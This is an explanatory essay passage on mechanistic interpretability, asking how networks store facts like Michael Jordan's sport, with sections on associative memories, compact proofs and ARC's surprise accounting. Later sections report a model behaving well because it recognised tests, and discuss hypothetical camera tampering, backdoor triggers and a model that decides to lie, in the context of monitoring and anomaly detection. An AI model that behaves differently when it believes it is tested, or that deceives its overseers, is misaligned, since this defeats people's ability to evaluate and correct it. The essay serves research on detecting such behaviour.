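Neuron 1 favours basketball for both men and neuron 2 favours baseball for both, but the totals favour the right sport for each man. Each neuron contributes the square of its activation to the right answer's total, so that contribution cannot be negative. If activations can be negative, a neuron's contributions to other answers can have either sign, and over many neurons they mostly cancel.

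For random keys and outputs, Garcia and colleagues prove that every right answer leads its closest rival by at least

1 − *C* √(*F* log *F* / (*md*))

where *C* is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. The lead stays positive if *md*, and hence the number of weights, grows in proportion to *F* log *F*. Going from 1,000 facts to 2,000 therefore requires about 2.2 times as many weights. The leads that they measured in networks built this way followed the formula closely.

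This is probably the clearest case of an explanation that meets the reductive standard. All the neurons follow one rule, neither neuron in the example distinguishes the two athletes on its own, and the answer follows from the sum. But the activations are still arbitrary, so explaining why Jordan's total is 5 requires the list of numbers, as expected from the argument about pure memorisation.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that almost any MLP can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory, after a correction for neurons that tend to be active together. This does not extend the explanation to every language model, because the stored outputs in the rewritten version are the ones the MLP already produces for those names. The formula uses the basketball output for Jordan without deriving it. It also fits networks that generalise, as does the description of every neuron as a lookup table.

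Networks built by formula need more weights than trained ones to store the same facts. Dugan and colleagues' MLPs needed between 5 and 150 times fewer weights than Nichani and colleagues' design, but still about 20 times more than MLPs trained in the ordinary way. Training the encoder and decoder instead of calculating them reduced that gap to about 4 times. Garcia and colleagues' most efficient version, which fits the incoming weights to the data instead of choosing them at random, still needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained MLP. A design can therefore match how storage grows with the number of facts without matching the mechanism, and trained networks apparently do something that these designs leave out.

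An MLP inside a transformer also receives noisy input, because attention delivers only an approximate copy of the key. Garcia and colleagues found that an MLP could store every fact correctly and still be of little use to the transformer until its right answers scored clearly higher than the wrong ones. In Dugan and colleagues' experiments, MLPs that held more facts were harder for the transformer to use. A complete explanation of a lookup has to cover approximate keys as well as exact ones.

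### When the embeddings hold the facts

These designs take the vectors for names as given and make the MLP store the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues analyse the reverse arrangement, in which each subject's embedding holds its attributes and the MLP selects the one requested in the prompt. Their proof uses an embedding with one block of numbers for each relation. In a miniature version, each block is a single number. Jordan's first block encodes his sport and is +1, which stands for basketball. His second block encodes some other attribute and is −1.

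For a prompt that asks for relation *j*, the MLP treats the number *b* in block ℓ as follows, where σ again sets negative values to zero:

σ(*b* − 2|*j* − ℓ|) − σ(−*b* − 2|*j* − ℓ|)

If the prompt asks for the sport, *j* is 1. The first block gives σ(1) − σ(−1) = 1. The second gives σ(−1 − 2) − σ(1 − 2) = 0, because both inputs to σ are negative. The MLP adds the results and outputs +1, which stands for basketball. Nothing in the formula refers to Jordan or to basketball, and the same MLP would work for any list of facts.

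To see whether training produces such a selector, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. They then froze the MLP, drew new random facts for the same subjects, and calculated embeddings that encoded the new facts in the format of the old embeddings. With these embeddings, the frozen MLP produced the new facts with substantial accuracy without retraining. In a control using transformers whose embeddings were kept random throughout training, the same procedure gave near-chance accuracy. The trained MLP must therefore have had a general way of extracting facts from the embeddings, since an MLP that stored the old facts itself could not have produced the new ones.

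Dugan and colleagues ran nearly the opposite test. They put a fact-storing MLP into a one-layer transformer, trained the rest of the transformer around it, and then swapped in an MLP with different facts. The transformer gave the new answers more than 99 per cent of the time. The facts moved with the MLP in this network, but with the embeddings in the network Ravfogel and colleagues studied. The answers alone would not have shown which arrangement a network used.

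Even here, the trained networks differ from the construction. With 16 relations and 4,096 subjects, the proof uses 1,153 dimensions, but the trained transformers memorised everything with 128. That is too few for separate blocks of the size used in the proof, so the attributes must overlap within the embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear map for each relation could still read the right attribute almost perfectly, including for subjects not used to fit the map.

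Storing facts in the embeddings still takes parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of attention and MLP weights therefore grows as the square of that logarithm, which is too slow for those weights to hold an ever longer list of random facts. The embedding table, which grew with the data in these experiments, must eventually hold most of the information.

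The selector is a mixed case under the two standards. We can explain everything the MLP does without mentioning any fact. But the explanation of the answer "basketball" begins with an embedding from which a linear probe can recover the sport. If "encode" means that a linear probe can recover the information, this explanation fails the reductive standard. It does meet the representational standard, and it passes a test in which researchers rewrite the state.

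### From possible mechanisms to actual ones

These constructions show how a network could store facts, but a large language model may store them differently. Nichani and colleagues leave open to what extent larger models use such memories, and Garcia and colleagues restrict their analysis to constructed MLPs in a single-layer transformer. A proof of capacity cannot show which method a model uses, because lookup tables, digit codes, sums of votes and structured embeddings can all produce the same answers.

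Even among small trained networks, the mechanism depends on the setting. The transformers that Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on large graphs arranged their vectors geometrically even though a plain lookup would have been enough. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found no such tendency in several simpler graphs. Their small transformers learned to name a neighbour of each of 60 nodes with over 99.9 per cent accuracy. But for chains and cycles, the distance between two nodes in the graph had almost no correlation (0.04) with the distance between their vectors. For a network of local links with some random long-range ones, the correlation was 0.63.

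Reddy and colleagues conclude that geometry appears when the task and the graph leave fewer ways to swap nodes without affecting the answers. This fits the cycle, where every node has an equivalent position, better than the chain, where no two do. The two studies also used different graphs and different measures of geometry, so their results may be compatible. But if the outcome varies this much among toy networks, nobody can infer how a language model works just because one arrangement is possible, or even because it appears in some trained network.

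Some conclusions from constructions carry over to trained networks. Dugan and colleagues derived a measure of how well the answers' vectors are separated. It predicted how large an MLP must be to store a fixed number of facts, both for trained MLPs and for the ones they constructed. This is useful, but closely spaced answers would probably make facts harder to store by any mechanism, so the match is weak evidence that trained and constructed MLPs use the same one.

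In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built a much simpler memory, with three neurons for every pairing of a subject and an answer. One of the three detects the subject and relation and adds the answer, much like Beckmann's idealised Jordan neuron. They used it to study prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", where the model has to work out the relation before it can recall the answer. With the memory fixed, they proved that attention learns to give the two halves of each example equal weight, while giving different examples different weights. The same pattern appeared when they used a trained MLP instead, which may have stored the facts in another way. A construction can therefore yield correct predictions about the rest of a network even if it is wrong about how the network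 stores facts.

Large models provide some direct evidence. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear probes to the vector at the last token of a subject's name in five pretrained models. They scored each probe 1 if it ranked the right answer first, ½ if it ranked it second, and so on. For people, the average score was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually in the second half of the network. This fits Nanda and colleagues' guess that earlier layers assemble a multi-token embedding for later layers to read. However, Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. It also doesn't show how the earlier layers assemble the embedding, which is the step the Google DeepMind team could not explain.

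Errors could help identify the mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues made their transformers too narrow to memorise everything. When those with learned embeddings were about 59 per cent accurate, 84 per cent of their errors were answers to a different question about the right subject. The figure was 39 per cent for transformers with random embeddings and similar accuracy, and chance would give less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet tested for this pattern in a large model. If a model often answered "Chicago" when asked for Michael Jordan's sport, that would suggest structured vectors, although the same errors could occur if relation words failed to suppress other attributes.

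In a stronger version of the transfer test, researchers would use maps fitted to real athletes to write an invented athlete's sport, team and birthplace into the vector at the end of an unfamiliar name, then check whether the later layers answer questions about all three. Success would establish that those layers select from whatever the vector contains. The early layers need a different test because they produce the vector. An account of them should use the model's weights to predict the sports of athletes whom the researchers did not use to develop the account.

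The interference account predicts that if the early layers of Pythia work like an associative memory, the overlaps between its vectors for names should determine which athletes the model gets wrong. Moving one athlete's vector towards those of players in another sport should also eventually change the model's answer to that sport. Many mechanisms would produce this change at some point, but only a correct account of the weights should predict how far the vector has to move, and which other athletes' answers would change if researchers removed that athlete's contribution from the weights.

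## How long an explanation may be and where it may stop

Suppose someone did derive athletes' sports from Pythia's weights. The derivation might still need a separate line for every athlete, in which case it may explain no more than a list of athletes and their sports. Neither standard settles whether it does, because neither limits the length of an explanation. Researchers have proposed two ways to score explanations that do take length into account. One measures how much an explanation shortens a proof that the model is accurate, and the other measures how much coincidence it leaves unexplained.

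### Short proofs of accuracy

Anyone can prove how accurate a model is by running it on every possible input and counting the right answers, but this proof is long and requires no understanding of the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that someone who understands the model should be able to prove nearly as much with far less calculation.

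Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to any number as to the number just below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million. Because attention takes weighted averages, a proof can skip most of them. For the input "5, 12, 40, 9", the proof only needs to check simpler inputs that keep the largest number and the last one, with at most one other number, such as "5, 5, 40, 9" and "12, 12, 40, 9". If the model answers 40 to all of these, it must also answer 40 to the original. An even shorter proof uses what the researchers learned about the head to deal with many small numbers at once.

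| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Understanding the model better can raise it again without lengthening the proof. The shortest proof in the table would have guaranteed only 34.9 per cent without a step based on the finding that some quantities in the model barely vary. Proofs of the same length also tended to give better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method partly because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, whichever technique produced the explanation.

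Assuming the worst case becomes a serious problem when errors combine. Gross and colleagues replaced several of the head's matrices with simple approximations, each with a small error. The worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than their actual combined error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network.

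Someone also has to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. So far, the method gives informative bounds within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model. Much of the error arises where several features act on the same neuron. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total feature strength at an average neuron. Penalising such overlap during training raised this share to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder still described the activations almost as accurately.

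Reducing the overlap would not remove the difficulty for fact lookup, because the signals for "Michael" and "Jordan" have to interact somewhere. That interaction is the step that most needs explaining, but it would count as an error in a proof that treats each feature separately.

Compact proofs are also of little use for a fixed list of facts. Checking a model on 1,500 athletes takes 1,500 runs, so a shorter proof would have to cover many athletes in one step. If the model has purely memorised each athlete's sport, there are no useful groups of athletes for a proof to cover together.

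An explanation can shorten a proof much more if the wording of the question varies. Suppose there are 100 ways to ask for each athlete's sport, which makes 150,000 prompts. If researchers could prove that the later layers read the sport from the athlete's vector in the same way for every athlete, they might need only about 1,500 checks of the vectors and 100 of the wordings. This explanation fails the reductive standard because it begins with a state that already contains the sport, but it would make the proof over ninety times shorter.

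### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, funded the work on compact proofs but doubts that anyone will be able to prove such guarantees for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are too strict because they must rule out every possible interaction between parts, even those nobody has reason to expect.

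Mathematicians have the same difficulty with π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but a tenth is the best guess because no known pattern favours one digit over another. ARC calls such an argument a *heuristic explanation*. It treats things as unrelated until someone points out a connection, which can change the conclusion. On the task of finding the largest number, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the model's true accuracy than the guarantees from the shorter proofs.

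Similarly, explaining the Jordan answer by a basketball component assumes that nothing else in the network outweighs the heads that copy the sport. A proof would have to rule out every possible counterweight, whereas a heuristic explanation can assume there is none until someone finds one.

ARC scores such explanations with what it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

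Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a fair coin toss. The first term counts the things in the explanation that just happened to be true. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. It outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each output were a fair coin toss, this result would carry 256 bits of surprise.

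| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three times in four | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the patterns imply that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other. For example, if one half computed "*A* and *B*", the other would compute "not *A* or not *B*". One half is always true, so the final OR is too. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, but the full explanation depends on it.

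ARC applies the same rule to memorised facts. If a network generalises, an explanation that uses the generalisation should have a lower total than a list of the network's answers. If no explanation does, the list is good enough. ARC also suggests comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, since there is no reason to expect a better explanation when the two are equal.

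### The cost of 1,500 athletes

Suppose there are 1,500 athletes in three equally common sports, and the athletes' names give no information about their sports. Each right answer then carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of surprise, for a total of about 2,377 bits. The last row of the table adds an invented clue that takes 50 bits to state and gives, for each athlete, a 60 per cent chance to one sport and 20 per cent to each of the other two.

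| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,377 | 2,377 |
| A list of 1,000 of the athletes | 1,585 | 792 | 2,377 |
| A list of all 1,500 | 2,377 | 0 | 2,377 |
| The clue alone | 50 | 2,056 | 2,106 |

Without a clue to the fact about an athlete, listing that fact lengthens the explanation by as much as it reduces the remaining surprise. The full list is therefore "good enough" in the sense that nothing scores better, but having no explanation scores just as well. This is because the score measures how much an explanation compresses the behaviour, and random facts cannot be compressed.

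The total length of the explanation is also the same however the network stores the sports. Explaining the voting networks that Garcia and colleagues built requires the formula for their outgoing weights, a way to generate the random incoming weights, and the list of facts. Explaining a network with one neuron per athlete requires a different short rule and the same list. The voting network comes much closer to meeting the reductive standard, but its explanation also takes at least 2,377 bits, so any reason for preferring it must be something other than length.

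*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) also proposes judging explanations by the length of their descriptions, but notes that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which people don't have. A formula with 1,500 random-looking votes may be as short as a list of athletes, but people can use the list more easily.

Related facts can take fewer bits to describe together than separately. Suppose that the 1,500 athletes play for 90 teams, all equally likely, and that each team plays one sport. Listing every athlete's team takes about 9,738 bits, and listing every athlete's sport separately brings the total to about 12,100. If the explanation instead lists each team's sport once, which takes 143 bits, the total is about 9,900. This saving does not show that the network gets the sport from the team. The network might store both for every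 athlete, and the shorter explanation would still score better on a measure based only on the network's answers.

### "Obama" after "Barack"

ARC wants an algorithm to build an explanation of a network while the network trains. It hopes that other programs could use the explanation to find dangerous behaviour, but does not expect that people can read it. In 2025, David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC until that January, argued that this plan has no clear account of where explanations should stop.

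When a language model reads "Barack", it predicts "Obama". The full reason includes an election, the politics that led up to it, and much of history before that, none of which is in the network. Matolcsi therefore thinks an explanation has to accept as given the *empirical regularity* that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", which the model learned from its data.

If explanations may take some patterns as given, someone has to decide which ones. "The model behaves nicely when asked to" is also a pattern that has held in every test so far. But a model might behave well because it is honest, or because it has worked out that passing the tests will gain it more freedom. Taking this pattern as given would hide that difference, which ARC most wants to detect. Matolcsi could not find a principle that would let an explanation stop at "Obama" but still require it to explain good behaviour.

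At the time, ARC proposed to avoid drawing a line by giving the algorithm a limited computation budget and a score that would direct it to the most important and most easily explained patterns first. Matolcsi replied with the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. Deriving both from gravity would be a more elegant explanation, so a score that rewards elegance might lead the algorithm to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model doesn't contain. Such discoveries could take unlimited work, and the algorithm might use up its budget before it reached anything related to deception.

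The example of the 90 teams has the same flaw on a smaller scale. Matolcsi considered limiting the explanation to what the model itself knows, but doubted that anyone could define that limit. He also questioned what such an explanation would explain. If a model solves problems by running code, its success depends partly on the program that runs the code, so an explanation limited to the model's knowledge might show only why the model expects to succeed.

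### Explaining computations and accepting data

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, replied that ARC now distinguishes between computation and data. It holds that everything that happens inside a fully specified computation should have an explanation, and that only facts about data from an unknown source may be taken as given.

ARC was previously willing to accept some logical facts as unexplained regularities, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano recalled this as a frightening position, because "the model tells the truth" might also be accepted without explanation. On the new view, the value of a queen needs an explanation because it follows from the rules of the game. Given a chess program and its opponent, researchers should be able to estimate how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning more accurately than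 they could by playing out a number of games.

Among facts about data, Christiano prefers simpler ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny part of the network can represent it. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it requires specifying the model. No sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic fact about the world. Sometimes nothing simpler is available, as when someone picks the values of a function at random and no explanation of those values is shorter than a list of them.

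This answers the worry about good behaviour well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about gravity, because someone still has to choose which facts about the data to include. Christiano acknowledges this and suggests including roughly the facts that the model has learned. He hopes to find them by learning whatever facts about the environment are needed to predict how well the model performs, but ARC has not tested this.

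A researcher at ARC defends treating models and data differently by arguing that training has shaped a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped nature that way. On this view, samples are an acceptable way to learn how often users ask for help with homework, but not to establish that a model is safe. The argument is less convincing for data that someone has planted to influence a model.

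In the Michael Jordan example, Christiano's line separates why the model outputs "basketball" from why that answer is correct. The first question is about fixed weights and a fixed prompt, so an explanation must cover the whole path from name to answer. The second also depends on what Jordan did, which no study of the weights can explain. Pointing out that the training data contain this fact helps answer only the second question.

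This position differs from both standards. It does not let an explanation stop at the basketball component in the vector at "Jordan", because the network computed that component. But it allows an explanation to use parts that encode the fact, such as a separate entry for Jordan if the weights contain one. For random facts, an explanation has to use something equivalent to such an entry.

### Matching random sampling

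If an explanation is allowed to be unreadable and as large as the network, researchers need a way to tell whether it explains anything. ARC's test is whether it helps predict the network's behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states this goal as the *matching sampling principle*.

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on *N* random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by *N*. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, if it receives a suitable explanation. The explanation may be at most about as long as the list of the network's weights. For random questions about the network, the estimator has to satisfy

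average squared error ≤ average variance ÷ *N*

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC admits it cannot define precisely. Roughly, the estimator must work out the answer from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a circuit's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the circuit outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Ordinary sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs but still estimate an average of 0 for the rest, until an explanation justified changing that estimate. By the same rule, finding that a model names the right sport for 100 athletes is evidence that it will do so for others, but doesn't explain why.

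The questions have to be random because an explanation could otherwise pass just by stating the answer. For example, "the model is right about 98 per cent of athletes" would pass a test whose only question was what that percentage is, but it would not help answer a question about the model's accuracy on athletes called Michael.

One of ARC's examples resembles a lookup table. A circuit has 100 inputs, but only the first ten affect the output. By chance, the circuit outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation should point out that the other 90 inputs don't matter. It should not mention the 49 per cent, because there is no reason for that figure. The estimator finds it by checking the 1,024 cases, or as many as it has time for.

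An explanation of how a network recalls sports could stop in the same place. It would show that the answer depends on the name and not on the wording of the question, and leave each athlete's sport to be read off. The researcher at ARC connects this division to a mathematical idea called *sophistication*. One describes an object by specifying a set of which it is a typical member, then giving the bits that pick it out of that set. The first part contains the structure. For the athletes, "a random assignment of three sports to 1,500 names" specifies the set, and the remaining 2,377 bits count as noise, even though they record which sport Jordan and every other athlete played.

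### Results on random networks

The clearest success so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They estimated each network's average output without running it.

For example, suppose a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Averaging its output over 100 random inputs would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.06.

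Calculating the average for a whole network is harder, because neurons in later layers receive correlated inputs that no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues keep track of the means, variances and correlations in each layer, along with higher-order quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. They then calculate how the next layer changes these numbers. For networks of a fixed depth, they proved that their best method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width, provided that the required error is small enough. (The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the standard function that sets negative values to zero.)

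In networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, the method needed roughly 10 to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to be as accurate. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. A sample of size *N* is useless for events much rarer than one in *N*, since they will probably never occur in it. With a similar amount of computation, the method estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than one in *N* with a relative error under 30 per cent.

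ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the remaining task is to update the explanation at each step of training. ARC expects this to be much harder. In a trained network, particular high-order quantities can become important, and the estimator will need advice about which ones to track.

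Memorised facts would produce many such quantities. The frequencies of the "Michael", "Jordan" and "basketball" signals, and the correlation between each pair, may not be enough to show that the two names together go with basketball. The estimator has to track all three signals together to capture that. A network that knows thousands of people could need thousands of these combinations, and advice that included each one would look much like a list of the facts.

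*Returning to ARC* describes the programme as two bets: that everything computational has an explanation, and that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it through training. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers at about 10 per cent. Matolcsi's estimate was much lower than the 10 to 20 per cent that he said was usual at ARC. The results on random networks are relevant to the first bet but provide little evidence about the second, because those networks were untrained.

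### Explaining a fact by its training data

The shortest description of a trained network may be the recipe for training it. The researcher at ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training are enough to reproduce the network. This description is very short, but anyone using it to predict a move has to repeat the training first.

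A language model's recipe also includes its training text, so one could explain a fact by pointing to the sentences the model learned it from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten training sentences begin "Michael Jordan played", and that nine continue with "basketball" and one with "baseball", which he played professionally for a season. A simple model that reproduces these frequencies gives "basketball" a probability of 90 per cent. Without the baseball sentence, the probability would be 100 per cent. Without one of the basketball sentences, it would be eight in nine, or about 89 per cent. Influence functions estimate such changes for a real network, where retraining without each sentence in turn would take far too much computation.

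Such an explanation shows why the model learned "basketball" and not "hockey". It can also show that an answer came from an unreliable source, or from sentences about another Michael Jordan. But it doesn't explain how the network stores the sport or retrieves it from the name. Also, removing a sentence from the data would not change a network that is already trained.

Theories of learning might explain why a network ends up with one arrangement and not another. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that researchers are beginning to develop a "mechanics" of training that predicts overall quantities, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own project to physics. They think theory could help test common assumptions in interpretability, such as the assumption that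 features correspond to directions in activation space. Explaining the Jordan answer by a "plays basketball" direction depends on this assumption.

Simon and colleagues also review evidence that networks with different designs learn similar representations, and that the similarity increases as models improve. If so, the structure of the data may explain much of how networks store what they learn. But recent work they cite finds that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. They also expect a mechanics of learning to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Researchers might use it to predict that a network of a certain size will store its facts in its embeddings, but they would need the training text to determine which sport the embedding for Jordan contains.

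A model might represent the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball because it was trained on the sentence "Michael Jordan played basketball". This explanation is not circular, because the sentence existed before the model and helped cause the state that needs explaining. It would fail the reductive standard if that standard applied to explanations by training data, since the sentence states the whole fact.

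## What each standard costs and what it is good for

Pointing to a sentence in the training data can help a developer choose better data for the next model. Many other tasks depend on what happens inside the existing model, such as correcting a stored fact, monitoring what the model takes to be true, predicting what it will do in unfamiliar situations, or finding out which of two mechanisms produced an answer. For some of these tasks, it is enough to find a state that represents the fact, while others also require knowing how that state arises.

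### Correcting a fact

Suppose a basketball player switches to baseball and a developer wants to update a model's output to match. Under the representational standard, the developer can look for a state that represents the player's sport and overwrite it. This can work even if nobody knows how the model stored the old fact. But the model may still be able to retrieve that fact in another way, which is a problem if the aim is to delete it.

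A derivation from parts could show what else an edit would change. For example, suppose an associative memory stores three basketball players, with the keys (1, 0) for Jordan and (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) for two teammates. A positive reading again means basketball and a negative one means baseball. The weights start as the sum of the three keys. To change a teammate's sport to baseball, the developer subtracts twice that teammate's key from the weights.

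| | Weights | Jordan | Teammate 1 | Teammate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | (2.2, 0) | 2.2 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| After editing teammate 1 | (1.0, −1.6) | 1.0 | −0.68 | 1.88 |
| After editing both | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Both edits succeed, but the memory now gives Jordan's sport as baseball too. Each teammate's key overlaps with Jordan's by 0.6, so each edit lowers Jordan's reading by 1.2. A developer who knew the overlaps could predict this, but one who knew only where to edit would have to check every other athlete afterwards. Anyone who edits a real language model today has to do the same kind of checking.

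### Monitoring what a model takes to be true

A probe can read a state while the model runs, with little extra computation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from the Google DeepMind team that had studied the athletes, gives several examples of how such states can be used. In one project, researchers found features that respond to a name depending on whether the model knows facts about the person or thing named. They then used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. Steering with these features made the model invent facts when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question. The researchers didn't need to know how the model looks up any of the facts to do this.

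In another example, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a vector for "this is a test", derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

The same work shows how easy it is to misread a model's internal state. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not bring out the bad behaviour. A researcher who tried only one of these might have concluded that the model behaves well even when it does not represent the situation as a test. But the vector may have changed only what the model said about being tested, and not whether it represented the situation as a test.

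Internal states that people can interpret are not necessarily more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. The Google DeepMind team expected probes built from a few interpretable features to generalise better than ordinary probes, but found that they mostly did not.

### A person in front of the camera

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Paul Christiano described a case where misreading a model's state would be dangerous. A model that predicts what a camera will show often predicts a smiling human face. It may expect a person to be standing there, or it may expect someone to tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face. Christiano imagines that researchers find a neuron representing the model's belief that a person is there. They confirm this by checking that faces appear on camera when the neuron is on, and that the neuron tends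 to be on when we would expect a person to be present.

A neuron that means "the camera will show a face" could pass both checks too.

| What the model expects | "Person there" neuron | "Face on camera" neuron | Predicted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person stands in front of the camera | on | on | face |
| The room is empty | off | off | no face |
| The room is empty, and someone feeds the camera a picture | off | on | face |
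| A person holds a picture of a face up to the lens | on | on | face |

If the test data contain only the first two situations, the neurons always agree and the checks cannot tell them apart. They differ in the third situation, where the "person there" neuron is off although the model predicts a face. An explanation that cites this neuron therefore distinguishes a real person from tampering. One that cites the "face on camera" neuron doesn't, though it would still be true and meet the representational standard, since that neuron represents something from which the prediction follows.

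In the fourth situation, the right neuron is on, but the model predicts the face from the picture. Researchers would have to switch the neuron off for this input and check whether the model still predicts the face.

Tampered examples may be hard to obtain, especially if only a very capable AI system would think of the tampering. Researchers could then try to work out what the neuron means from how the model computes its activation. A neuron that responds to someone walking into the room, but not to signs that someone is about to replace the camera's signal, is more likely to mean "person there". This is a reason to explain how a state arises, but the explanation need not meet the reductive standard, because it could start from earlier parts of the model that already represent the person.

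Christiano does not expect to find a single "human neuron" in a real model. He thinks the same reasoning applies if a direction or a more complicated function of the activations represents the person, and that the hard part in each case is finding the representation. He considers this kind of explanation a fairly modest goal because it need not be short or readable. He conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He also conjectured that researchers can efficiently find a way to tell actions that keep people safe from actions that only make them look safe. If the second conjecture is false, even perfectly labelled examples would not be enough to train a monitor. He had no strong argument for either conjecture and no counterexample to either.

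### Explaining normal behaviour to detect abnormal behaviour

Researchers might not need to find the "person there" neuron if they can explain why the model normally makes the predictions it does. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) sets out this approach, using the example of a model that predicts what cameras will see in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

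1. Collect ordinary cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does stay there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and the inputs, of why the model predicts a steady image of a diamond in these cases.
3. When the model predicts the same image in a new case, check whether the explanation still accounts for it. If not, raise an alarm.

Suppose a model predicts that a diamond will look the same in two frames of video, and the normal explanation is that light reflects off the same arrangement of atoms in both. If the model predicts that a robber will swap the diamond for a fake between the frames, it will still predict the same image. But the normal explanation fails, because the atoms have changed and the image looks the same only if the robber designed the fake to match.

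For facts, this method depends on how far back the explanation goes. Suppose an attacker has altered a model so that a trigger phrase makes the early layers write a basketball component at a hockey player's name. Attention then copies the component to the end of the prompt as usual, and the model answers "basketball". If the explanation starts from the component, this would look normal. If it also covers the early layers, the method could flag the answer, even if the explanation cited a separate neuron for each athlete and so failed the reductive standard.

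Ramana Kumar objected in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that the normal explanation may also cover bad cases, because it describes circuits rather than diamonds. A circuit that seems to represent "the same object is still there" may do so only on ordinary inputs, and could keep producing the usual prediction when the object has changed. Vikrant Varma added the example of a model that considers deceiving people every time it answers. That deliberation is part of the normal explanation, so the explanation would also cover the occasion when the model decides to lie.

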